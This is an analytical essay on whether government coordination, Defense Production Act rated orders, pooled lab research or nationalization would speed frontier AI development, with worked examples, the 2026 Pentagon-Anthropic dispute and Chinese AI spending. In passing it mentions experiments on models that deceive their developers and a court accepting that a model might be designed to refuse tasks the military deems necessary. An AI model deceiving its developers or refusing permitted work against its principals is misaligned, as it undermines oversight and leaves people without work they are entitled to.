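Some investments pay off only if other companies make theirs too. A new chip plant needs memory, packaging, and data centers with enough electricity to run its chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wafer plant, a memory plant and a packaging plant would each earn $3 billion if all three opened, and that each would lose $2 billion if either of the others was missing. A company that thinks each of the other two is 60% likely to build puts the chance of both at 36%. Its expected result is

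0.36 × $3 billion − 0.64 × $2 billion = −$0.2 billion,

so it doesn't build. If all three reason this way, they give up a combined profit of $9 billion. A government could break the deadlock by getting them to commit together, possibly without spending anything.

Companies often coordinate on their own. Purchase commitments like Alphabet's assure a supplier that it will have a customer. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced a joint venture called Stargate in January 2025 to build data centers, and Musk's Terafab would put chipmaking under the same ownership as the data centers it supplies. Contracts are harder to arrange when one party is a utility that needs a regulator's approval, or when so many companies have to commit that no single customer can sign with all of them.

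Rival labs also repeat each other's work. If three labs each spend $500 million to learn that the same training method fails, $1 billion of that spending is duplication. Sharing the result would help a competitor and give spies more places to steal it from. American law is fairly lenient toward joint research, but an agreement among the leading labs to stop competing on models could bring an antitrust suit. Labs can avoid some duplication by licensing technology, hiring each other's staff or buying a smaller rival, though regulators might block a merger of the largest labs.

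When the supply of chips is fixed, they go at market prices to whoever expects to earn the most from them, but the government may value another use more. Meta's recommender systems bring in advertising revenue, while an experiment to test whether a model deceives its developers may bring in nothing. An official could move chips from the recommender systems to the experiment, but might also move them away from frontier research, for example to analyze satellite images for the Pentagon. If a lab expects to earn more from the chips than their owner does, it can simply rent them, as Anthropic did from its rival xAI.

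Permissions are the clearest case, because a company can't buy an environmental approval or the right to run a power line across an unwilling owner's land. In 2024, Amazon paid $650 million for a data-center campus beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That November, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected an agreement that would have raised the plant's direct supply to the campus from 300 to 480 megawatts. About seven months later, Amazon instead signed a much larger deal with the plant's owner to get power through the ordinary grid.

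Congress could speed up some permits at little public cost. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a permitting deal that Senate negotiators from both parties unveiled on September 30. It would give agencies two years to finish the most detailed environmental reviews and one year for shorter ones, give opponents 150 days to sue, and expand FERC's authority over interstate transmission lines. The deal could save some projects years, but a project that begins a two-year review in 2027 won't be ready for the chips that TSMC's new plants make in 2028.

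### How the Defense Production Act moves a buyer up the queue

Most plans for a national AI project assume that the government would use the Defense Production Act. The Act's main tool is the rated order, a contract that a supplier must fill before its ordinary ones. Under federal rules, orders rated DX, for the most urgent programs, go ahead of those rated DO, which go ahead of everything else. A supplier has to accept a rated order in most circumstances, and it uses the same rating when it buys parts, so the priority passes down the supply chain. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly for routine military supplies.

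A customer with a rated order still pays the normal price and gets only a better place in the queue. Suppose a factory makes ten large transformers a month, and four customers have each ordered ten. The government then gives a priority rating to the order from the last customer in the queue, an AI data center.

| Customer | Delivery before the rating | Delivery after the rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
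| Utility A | Month 1 | Month 2 | 1 month later |
| Utility B | Month 2 | Month 3 | 1 month later |
| Hospital group | Month 3 | Month 4 | 1 month later |
| AI data center | Month 4 | Month 1 | 3 months sooner |

The data center gets its transformers three months sooner, and the other customers wait a combined three months longer. The factory still makes 40 transformers in four months. AI development could still speed up, since a hospital's transformers don't help train models. But if Utility B has to connect the data center to the grid, the data center may get its transformers in month 1 and then wait longer for electricity. And if the government gives all four customers the same rating, they go back to their original order.

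A lab can place rated orders only under a government contract or with an agency's authorization. The rating binds only companies that American law can reach. Officials could make Nvidia deliver to a national project before it delivers to Microsoft, and could make TSMC's plants in Arizona fill the project's orders first. But the longest waits for chips begin at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and at ASML in the Netherlands, where officials have no such power.

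The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, for instance by reserving part of a factory's output. He must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The forced sale of computing power in *AI 2027* would probably have to rest on this authority. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. It is uncertain how far the remaining powers reach, and the Pentagon's threat to use the Act in its dispute with Anthropic didn't settle the question.

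Another part of the Act pays for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy. It is the only part that directly adds supply, and its budget is small by AI industry standards. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations since fiscal year 2020, of which $10 billion came from one pandemic law. Purchases and subsidies for a single shortfall normally need an act of Congress if they exceed $50 million, which is about what Alphabet spends on property and equipment every two hours. The president can waive some of the limits in an emergency.

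The Pentagon has requested $30.4 billion for the Defense Production Act in fiscal year 2027, more than twice what Congress has provided since 2020. But $18.8 billion of that would go to chemicals, minerals, missiles and munitions. The agencies may also struggle to spend money well. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser now at the Hudson Institute, found that the Pentagon's offices for the Act are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects. Politics can also influence which projects get funded. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest money had gone to a pipeline carrying natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

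The Act's least familiar tool is the voluntary agreement, which lets competitors cooperate under government supervision. They have a defense against antitrust suits if they did only what the agreement allowed. The attorney general must first find that no agreement with less effect on competition would serve the purpose.

In June 2026 Trump authorized the Pentagon to use such agreements for munitions. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, wanted companies to work together on "nasty issues in the supply chain." The idea had taken nine months to reach authorization, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. At its recent pace, OpenAI's compute nearly triples in nine months, so an agreement among AI labs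 that took as long could be out of date before they signed it.

Labs might use an agreement to pool research or to tell each other about dangerous behavior they find in their models. They could conceivably use one to slow down together, if officials decided that this helped national defense. Antitrust protection makes cooperation easier, but that cooperation might not bring AI sooner.

### Is the Act still in force?

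Most of the Defense Production Act's powers will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them again. They were due to expire on September 30, but Trump signed a stopgap spending law in early September that extended them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the new date, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) confirms that the signed law covers defense production.

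A few sections of the Act never expire, including those on voluntary agreements and on protecting companies from liability when they comply with the Act (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If Congress missed the December deadline, competitors could therefore still cooperate under government supervision, but the government would lose its power to issue new rated orders and to fund new capacity. Those powers have lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

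Congress is considering a longer extension, H.R. 7688, which would renew the Act until September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. It would also restrict rated orders and allocations to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This may not restrict AI much, because the president can declare a national emergency himself. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would go further, limiting control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, plus a possible 180-day extension. A national project that planned to direct chips for three years would exceed that limit.

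Congress last extended the Act through the annual defense bill, but this year's bill has an uncertain future, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, and the outgoing Congress has little time left. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, so another short extension seems likely. Short extensions are enough to move an order up the queue, but they do less to reassure a manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory that won't open until 2029.

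### What quotas fixed in 1942

The United States relied heavily on priority ratings early in the Second World War, and they stopped working well within about a year. Military buyers rated their orders, and suppliers filled the highest-rated orders first. Since a buyer had little reason to accept a low rating, more and more orders got the top one. Officials added higher ratings, up to AAA for emergencies, and demand for those grew too. A steel mill with 100 tons of steel and 130 tons of top-rated orders couldn't tell from the ratings which 30 tons to leave unfilled.

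The government had also ordered more than the country could make. In July 1942 the Maritime Commission canceled the New Orleans boatbuilder Andrew Higgins's contract for 200 cargo ships because there wasn't enough steel. The shipyard he was building for the job had already used up steel and labor.

That summer the War Production Board, which ran industrial mobilization, told large metal users to report their needs directly to it. Its staff then had to judge thousands of applications from individual plants, often without knowing whether the plants that made a tank's engine and its gun would get their metal at the same time. In November the board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which was designed largely by Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker and one of its vice chairmen.

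Under the plan, the board first estimated how much steel, copper and aluminum would be available in the next quarter. The Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and several other agencies said how much they needed, and the board cut the requests until they fit the supply. Suppose there were 100 tons of steel, and the Army asked for 60, the Navy for 50 and civilian agencies for 30. The board might give them 45, 35 and 20. Each agency divided its quota among its main contractors, and they passed shares on to their subcontractors. Mills filled orders that came with an allotment number, which counted the metal against the agency's quota.

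The Army in this example knows before it starts that it is 15 tons short, so it can cancel a whole order of trucks and finish its tanks rather than end up with half of each. Controlling only three metals kept the paperwork manageable, and it gave the board control over most war production because nearly every weapon needed at least one of them.

Historians disagree about how much the plan increased production. The board's official history credits it with finally matching production programs to available materials. In *The Paradox of Planning in World War II* (1996), the economic historian Hugh Rockoff argued that the plan came too late to explain the production boom. It began operating in the second quarter of 1943 and took full effect that July. Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who had worked at the board, later estimated American output of combat munitions in 1944 prices.

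| Year | Combat munitions output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | $4.5 billion | 200% |
| 1942 | $20 billion | 344% |
| 1943 | $38 billion | 90% |
| 1944 | $42 billion | 11% |

Most of the growth came before the plan could have had much effect. But without the plan, output might have stalled or fallen as shortages spread. The economic historian Alexander Field has found that manufacturing productivity declined during the war, and he blames this partly on shortages and hoarding, which the plan was meant to reduce.

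Two other changes make its effect hard to isolate. The board's economists, including Simon Kuznets, had shown that the military's program for 1943 was impossible, and in late 1942 the military cut it from about $93 billion to $80 billion. A 14% cut would have eased shortages under any system. New plants were also opening, and aluminum production roughly tripled between 1941 and 1943.

If the plan caused all of the 11% growth in 1944, a similar gain in AI compute would save about 33 days while the world's stock triples each year. This rough comparison suggests that good allocation would save weeks rather than years. A modern version would also be harder to run. In 1943 American officials could add up nearly all the steel, copper and aluminum available to American factories and set quotas to match. Today they would need quotas for wafers, memory and packaging, most of which come from Asia,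 where other governments and customers also have claims on them.

### How much would labs learn from each other?

Pooling the leading labs' research methods would probably bring AI forward by a few weeks to three months, on top of any gain from pooling compute. The gain is limited because methods already spread quickly. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as the full version of o1, and published a description of its training method.

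Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California, where most American labs have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Labs can also learn a lot by using each other's products. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models anyone could download trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the gap between the top model and the tenth on a popular ranking by users shrank from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year.

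Close scores don't prove that labs use the same methods. Five labs could reach the same level with different tricks, and then combining the tricks would help. The gain depends on how long a lab can keep a discovery to itself and how much of it would be useful elsewhere. Suppose secrets last L months, so each of the leader's four rivals has about L months of improvements the leader hasn't copied. The leader has found many of them independently, and others won't fit its models. If a share c is both new and usable, and methods account for half of AI progress, the time saved is

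½ × 4 × L × c months.

| How long secrets last | 10% of each rival's secrets are new and usable | 25% are new and usable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.6 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 1.2 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 2.4 months | 6 months |

The first two rows fit the evidence on how quickly methods spread. The last row could become realistic if labs publish less and use their best models internally for a long time before releasing them. The values of c are guesses. The formula also assumes that rivals' secrets don't overlap, which makes the results somewhat too high.

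Labs would get this gain only once. After that, they would benefit mainly from no longer duplicating each other's experiments. The best comparison may be Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987 with federal support. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in 1996 that it led its members to cut their own research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year, which they interpreted as a sign of less duplication. If AI labs could do the same research with 9% less compute and use the freed compute for new experiments, they would get about 10% more research from their chips. If compute grows fourfold a year, that gain would equal up to 25 days of growth.

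Some duplication is useful because nobody knows which approach will work. The Manhattan Project, which was far more centralized than the AI industry, developed several ways of making bomb material at once. A merged AI project could also fund several teams, but its leaders would have to keep paying for approaches they thought were wrong. Separate companies pursue different approaches without anyone planning it.

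Safety research may be easier to share, since a lab loses less by telling a competitor how to catch a deceptive model than by telling it how to train a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. An agreement with antitrust protection could make such exchanges routine. They might speed up AI development a little by preventing failures that would force labs to stop, but it is hard to estimate how many months that would save.

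### What Washington's AI coordinators can do

As far as is publicly known, none of the bodies the US government set up in 2026 to coordinate AI policy can move chips between companies or order a lab to share its research. The most prominent is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026).

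The White House hasn't published details of the Super Intelligence Force's powers. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* cites reports by the Wall Street Journal and Politico, which obtained the group's charter. The charter calls for recommendations and a report within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. It covers risks to infrastructure and biosecurity, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from too much regulation. The group may also propose a law requiring labs to report security breaches to the government.

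Clayton has described the government's role as "the cop on the beat," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He wants companies to report incidents quickly, and he expects officials to check that companies keep the promises they made in a voluntary White House accord in September. These are mostly ways of overseeing the labs. Faster reporting could help labs avoid repeating each other's accidents, but it wouldn't get them more chips or electricity.

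The members of the Super Intelligence Force have more power in their own jobs than the group has. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department can place rated orders, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. If the members agreed on a plan, they could start parts of it under existing law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the group for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Congress would have to fund a large program.

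The Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own in November to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will go after foreign governments, criminal groups and fraudsters who try to compromise or misuse American AI. This work could help labs keep their methods secret from China, which would protect the American lead but not speed up American research.

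## What could a government takeover subtract?

A government that took over the leading AI labs would gain their chips, but it could lose some of the investment, sales and staff that made those labs grow. The United States has never seized a frontier lab, so nobody has measured these losses. The closest test came in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply its technology and then tried to bar the company from defense work.

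### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, but Anthropic refused.

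Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later he labeled the company a supply chain risk instead, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

The Pentagon couldn't drop Claude quickly. Its March 6 removal order allowed up to 180 days, and the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran later that month, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported.

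Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the label based on a law about adversaries. She found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. She also noted that officials had treated the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other label. That label rests on a broader law, which covers manipulation by "any person," according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority accepted that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can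 therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

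So far, Anthropic has kept its restrictions and the Pentagon has had to replace a supplier it relied on. But the government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. No court has decided whether the government could use the Act to force a lab to train a model it objects to, and nobody at Anthropic has had to choose between building such a model and resigning.

### Would investors keep paying?

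Someone who pays for a data center expects to earn the money back over several years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data center costs $10 billion and will return $13 billion, and that investors see a 25% chance of a government takeover. If the government would repay the full cost, the expected return is

0.75 × $13 billion + 0.25 × $10 billion = $12.25 billion.

If it would repay only half the cost, the expected return falls to $11 billion, and an investor who could earn $11.5 billion elsewhere would no longer build.

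The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, so seizure without payment is unlikely. In the First World War the government took over the railroads and guaranteed their owners the average income of three earlier years. A similar promise might satisfy the owners of existing data centers. But it would give them no reason to build more, and when the stock of compute triples every year, most of it comes from new chips. Compensating owners for shares in a lab is harder than compensating them for buildings, because most of the shares' value comes from profits the lab hasn't made yet, and a cap on returns would reduce that value the most.

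Investors kept backing Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. In February, shortly before Hegseth's ultimatum, they valued the company at $380 billion. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that on November 19 the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, at a valuation above $1 trillion, and that the shares closed 17% above the offer price.

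This is good evidence that a lab can raise money while fighting the government over a contract, but weak evidence about a takeover. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing all of that business would hardly affect investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus listed possible nationalization as a political risk. People bought the shares anyway, presumably because they thought nationalization was unlikely.

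Anthropic had about $900.9 billion of commitments in November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. Even with the proceeds of the listing, that covers less than a quarter of the commitments, so customers and future investors have to supply the rest. If they decided not to, the effect could reach chip orders within months.

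Anthropic can also cancel some of the commitments. Its agreements with SpaceX, which should cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, let either side leave on 90 days' notice after early 2027. If Anthropic canceled, SpaceX could rent the computers to another lab, or the government could take over the contract. The country would lose compute only later, if SpaceX and others responded to weaker demand by building less.

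### Customers and staff

A project that stopped serving customers would have more chips for research but less money for new ones. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $67 billion. If a takeover ended all of Anthropic's sales, replacing that revenue would cost the government about half as much each year as the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost in today's economy. The government would also have to replace the revenue of OpenAI and the other AI companies.

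A government action has already interrupted sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned them off for all customers to ensure compliance, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. The models returned after the department lifted the restrictions.

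Anthropic says its exclusion from military work has cost it billions of dollars in missed business. The company made this estimate while it was suing the government, and no court has confirmed it. Even if the loss is real, other sales outweighed it, and revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter.

Customers also supply information. Their requests and corrections show a lab where its model fails, and the lab trains the next model on some of them. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a thought experiment by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, describes the loss of this information as one of several ways a takeover could weaken a lab. In the scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove restrictions from a model. Employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four important researchers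 leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganize.

The scenario is invented, but some of its assumptions are sound. Many senior researchers are already rich, so higher pay won't necessarily keep them. Senior employees who left OpenAI after disagreements about safety founded Anthropic. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

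Google lost very few people over Maven, however, and it later returned to military AI work. Researchers might also object less to a national project in a war than to a contract in peacetime, and some would join because they thought it important. If the government took over only one lab, its staff could move to a rival. If it took over all of them, anyone who wanted to keep working on frontier AI would have to stay or go abroad. That would reduce resignations but wouldn't make unwilling people work hard. Security clearance requirements would exclude other researchers, including many from China.

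### Security rules, contracts and the handover

Small delays add up when each experiment depends on the one before it. Suppose an experiment takes ten days and a new security review adds one more. A team that could run 36 experiments a year can now run 33. If methods account for half of AI progress and improve about 9% more slowly as a result, the project loses about 17 days of progress a year.

Secrecy can slow work less if people inside the project can talk freely. At Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, scientists discussed each other's work within the fence. An AI project could do the same at one secure site, but this would be harder across dozens of data centers run by different companies. Secrecy rules might still be worth the delay, because they would make it harder for China to steal the results.

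Public purchasing can cause much longer delays. In October 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft for a cloud-computing contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, a court halted the work, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, it grows more than tenfold in the 20 months between the award and the cancellation. A government project could avoid much of this delay by letting companies keep buying under their existing contracts, and Congress could exempt the project from ordinary purchasing rules. The Manhattan Project negotiated many of its contracts without competitive bidding.

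Owners could also sue over the takeover. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them. A president who took over AI labs without authorization from Congress would risk the same result, after the companies had already stopped hiring and signing leases. If Congress authorized the takeover, the owners would probably sue mainly over how much the government owed them, which needn't delay the research.

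### How a fourfold gain can disappear

Suppose a government takeover gives the leading lab four times its compute at once, slightly more than merging the five largest labs would. Without the takeover, the lab's compute would have quadrupled every year. After the takeover, investors invest less and public money covers only part of the shortfall, so the project's compute grows by a smaller factor, h, each year.

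After t years the project has 4 × h^t times the lab's original compute. The lab by itself would have had 4^t times as much. The two are equal when

4 × h^t = 4^t, which gives t = ln(4) / ln(4/h).

If the project's compute triples each year, it falls behind after 4.8 years. If it only doubles, it falls behind after two.

The time-saving formula shows how the lead shrinks before then. The project starts a year ahead. After t years its compute is 4 × (h/4)^t times what the lab would have had, so its lead in years is

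ln(4 × (h/4)^t) / ln(4) = 1 − t × ln(4/h) / ln(4).

| Years after the takeover | Compute triples each year | Compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| 1 | 9.5 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 2 | 7 months ahead | Level |
| 3 | 4.5 months ahead | 6 months behind |
| 4 | 2 months ahead | 12 months behind |
| 5 | 2 weeks behind | 18 months behind |

Growth could slow to threefold even if no investor withdrew. A project with four times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have had about 43% of the world's operating compute, and its growth would soon be limited by how fast the world's total grows. Twofold growth is more pessimistic, because the project's share of that total would be shrinking.

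A slow handover makes both results worse. If the project's compute doesn't grow for six months while lawyers and engineers complete the merger, its lead shrinks to six months before that growth starts. The project falls behind 2.9 years after the takeover with threefold growth, and 1.5 years after it with twofold growth.

The government could spend more to prevent this. To restore fourfold growth in the twofold case, it would have to supply two thirds of the compute the project adds in the first year. Starting from OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, that is about 14 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as were operating worldwide at the time.

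Whether the fading matters depends on when advanced AI would arrive. If it arrives 18 months after the takeover, the project has more compute than the lab would have had in both columns of the table, and investment lost later can't delay it. If it arrives after five years, the project has less compute than the lab would have had in both columns.

### Partial control or a full takeover?

A government that understood these drawbacks might choose what some AI governance researchers call soft nationalization, in which it tightens its control over the labs as threats grow and takes ownership only as a last resort. It could place permanent inspectors in their offices, as it does at nuclear power plants. It could also demand seats on their boards, require approval for large training runs, or restrict who may use their models.

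There are strong reasons to expect the US government to leave the AI labs private. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work is so closely tied to their other products that separating it would be difficult. American politicians have usually credited competition for the country's technological lead. And a government that mainly wants to stop theft, or to keep a model away from hostile users, can do so without buying a company. In 2026, for example, the US government restricted exports of particular models, excluded one supplier from defense work and persuaded companies to sign a voluntary accord, while the labs remained private.

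Partial control would avoid some of the losses from a takeover, but it would also give up most of the gain, because five labs with government inspectors would still each have their own chips. It also might not stay partial. In jhallard's scenario, the fight over one model frightens investors, so the government guarantees the lab's debts. In return it demands board seats and more classified work, and the lab slows down until competitors overtake it. Anthropic's stock market listing is evidence against the early part of this scenario, since investors kept paying. The later part depends on other labs staying free of the same controls.

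The opposing view is that these losses would seem unimportant in a crisis. If the president believed that China was months away from a decisive military advantage, the effect of a takeover on investment in 2030 would hardly affect the decision. Even jhallard, who thinks coercion could be self-defeating, assumes that a government with enough at stake would change the law to get control. In the worked example, officials have another reason to accept the losses, because the extra compute arrives at once while the damage builds up over years.

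Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War and still lost in the Supreme Court, so a president who wanted to take over AI labs would probably need Congress to agree. A crisis might also come too late for a takeover to speed up development much, because officials could be most willing to act after a lab had already built an alarming system, when most of the work was done. In peacetime, partial control seems more likely than a takeover. A takeover becomes plausible if Congress and the president both see an emergency, but its effect on when advanced AI arrives would depend heavily on how early they saw it.

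### Using control to slow down

A government might take over AI development in order to slow it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a national project be ready to give up on building AGI quickly if it finds strong evidence that it can't do so safely. Both its technical staff and its leaders should be able to call an emergency pause. A board of experts, with powers granted by Congress, would decide whether to train each new model.

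These safeguards would delay the project even if nobody found a serious problem. If the board took a month to approve each new model, the project trained three a year, and all other work stopped during each review, it would lose three months a year. In practice, researchers could keep testing ideas while they waited, so the loss would be smaller. A one-year pause would erase the lead from a fourfold gain in compute, even if private investment never slowed.

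Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that the Defense Production Act might let the government claim so much computing power that private labs could no longer train frontier models. If it does, a national project could stop American frontier development by pausing its own work. No private lab can do that today, because its competitors would carry on. Political support for slowing down has grown. In 2026, for example, Amodei called for the industry to slow its development. Trump has largely rejected calls for more regulation, but a later president with the same powers could decide differently.

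## Is the answer different where private capital is scarcer?

A government can add a larger share of AI spending where private companies spend less, but it speeds up AI only if a lack of money was holding those companies back. The best test is China, where state-owned companies have supplied plenty of electricity and buildings but advanced chips have stayed scarce. The European Union and the Gulf states can buy American chips, though most of those chips would probably have been used in other countries anyway.

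Measured by spending alone, a public program would make a much bigger difference in China, where private companies invest less. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are on course for about $100 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by 张. The four big American companies plan to spend about seven times as much. A public program of $60 billion a year would add 8% to the American companies' spending and 60% to the Chinese companies'. If compute tripled every year in both countries and rose in line with spending, the program would save 26 days in the United States and five months in China. However, Chinese buyers can't turn money into compute as easily.

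### What Chinese companies and the state spend

Lee, in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, gives two forecasts of private spending in 2026. Goldman Sachs forecasts more than $70 billion of AI investment by the leading Chinese internet companies, while the investment manager Capital Group forecasts $118 billion of total capital spending by large Chinese technology companies. In May, ByteDance alone was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). ByteDance is the biggest spender, but outsiders have to estimate its actual spending because it is a private company.

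The state's share is harder to estimate. Bank of America put China's total AI capex for 2025 at 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion), according to Fintech News Hong Kong, and the public part at up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion), according to Tech Wire Asia. At 400 billion yuan, the state would supply more than half the total, leaving $28–42 billion for private companies. But SemiAnalysis counts over $50 billion of capex by the four internet companies that year. Even though not all of their capex is for AI, the two estimates are hard to reconcile.

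The question is hard to answer partly because it is unclear which investors count as the state. Researchers led by Zhang Yu at Renmin University expected "corporate" AI investment of 490 billion yuan in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Their total includes investment by the three big state-owned telecom operators.

Chinese government guidance funds, which invest state money in favored industries, have amassed commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. This is the largest figure in circulation but the least useful here, because it covers every favored industry and counts the capital the funds registered, whether or not anyone paid it in. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between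 2000 and 2023, or less than $8 billion a year on average. Even that may be too high. An earlier study, CSET's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated a few billion dollars a year at most and warned that guidance-fund spending was probably overstated.

A plan reported in June 2026 may not add new money either. Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) says officials were drafting a program to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centers. State telecom companies would run most of them. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia* adds that government bonds would supply much of the money and that the total excludes Alibaba's and Tencent's own spending.

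The consultancy Trivium China pointed out the next day that officials had announced the same 2 trillion yuan in January 2025, as the total investment they expected their data infrastructure guidelines to bring about (Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026)). A forecaster whose baseline already included the 2025 figure should add little or nothing for the 2026 one. The draft was also at an early stage and could change.

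### Who pays for the leading labs?

China's largest AI developers mostly pay for computing themselves. ByteDance planned to cover much of its 2026 spending from the roughly $50 billion of profit it made in 2025. The hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek and paid for its early work. Lee reports that Alibaba raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares after its capital spending rose 75% and its profit fell 75% in the second quarter. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had negative free cash flow that quarter for the first time on record. The biggest companies are therefore starting to need outside money, but Alibaba could still get it from the stock market.

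State money matters much more for startups. Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in American firms in 2025 and $12.4 billion in Chinese firms. Government funds filled some of that gap. Wang found that state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money going into Chinese venture funds in 2024.

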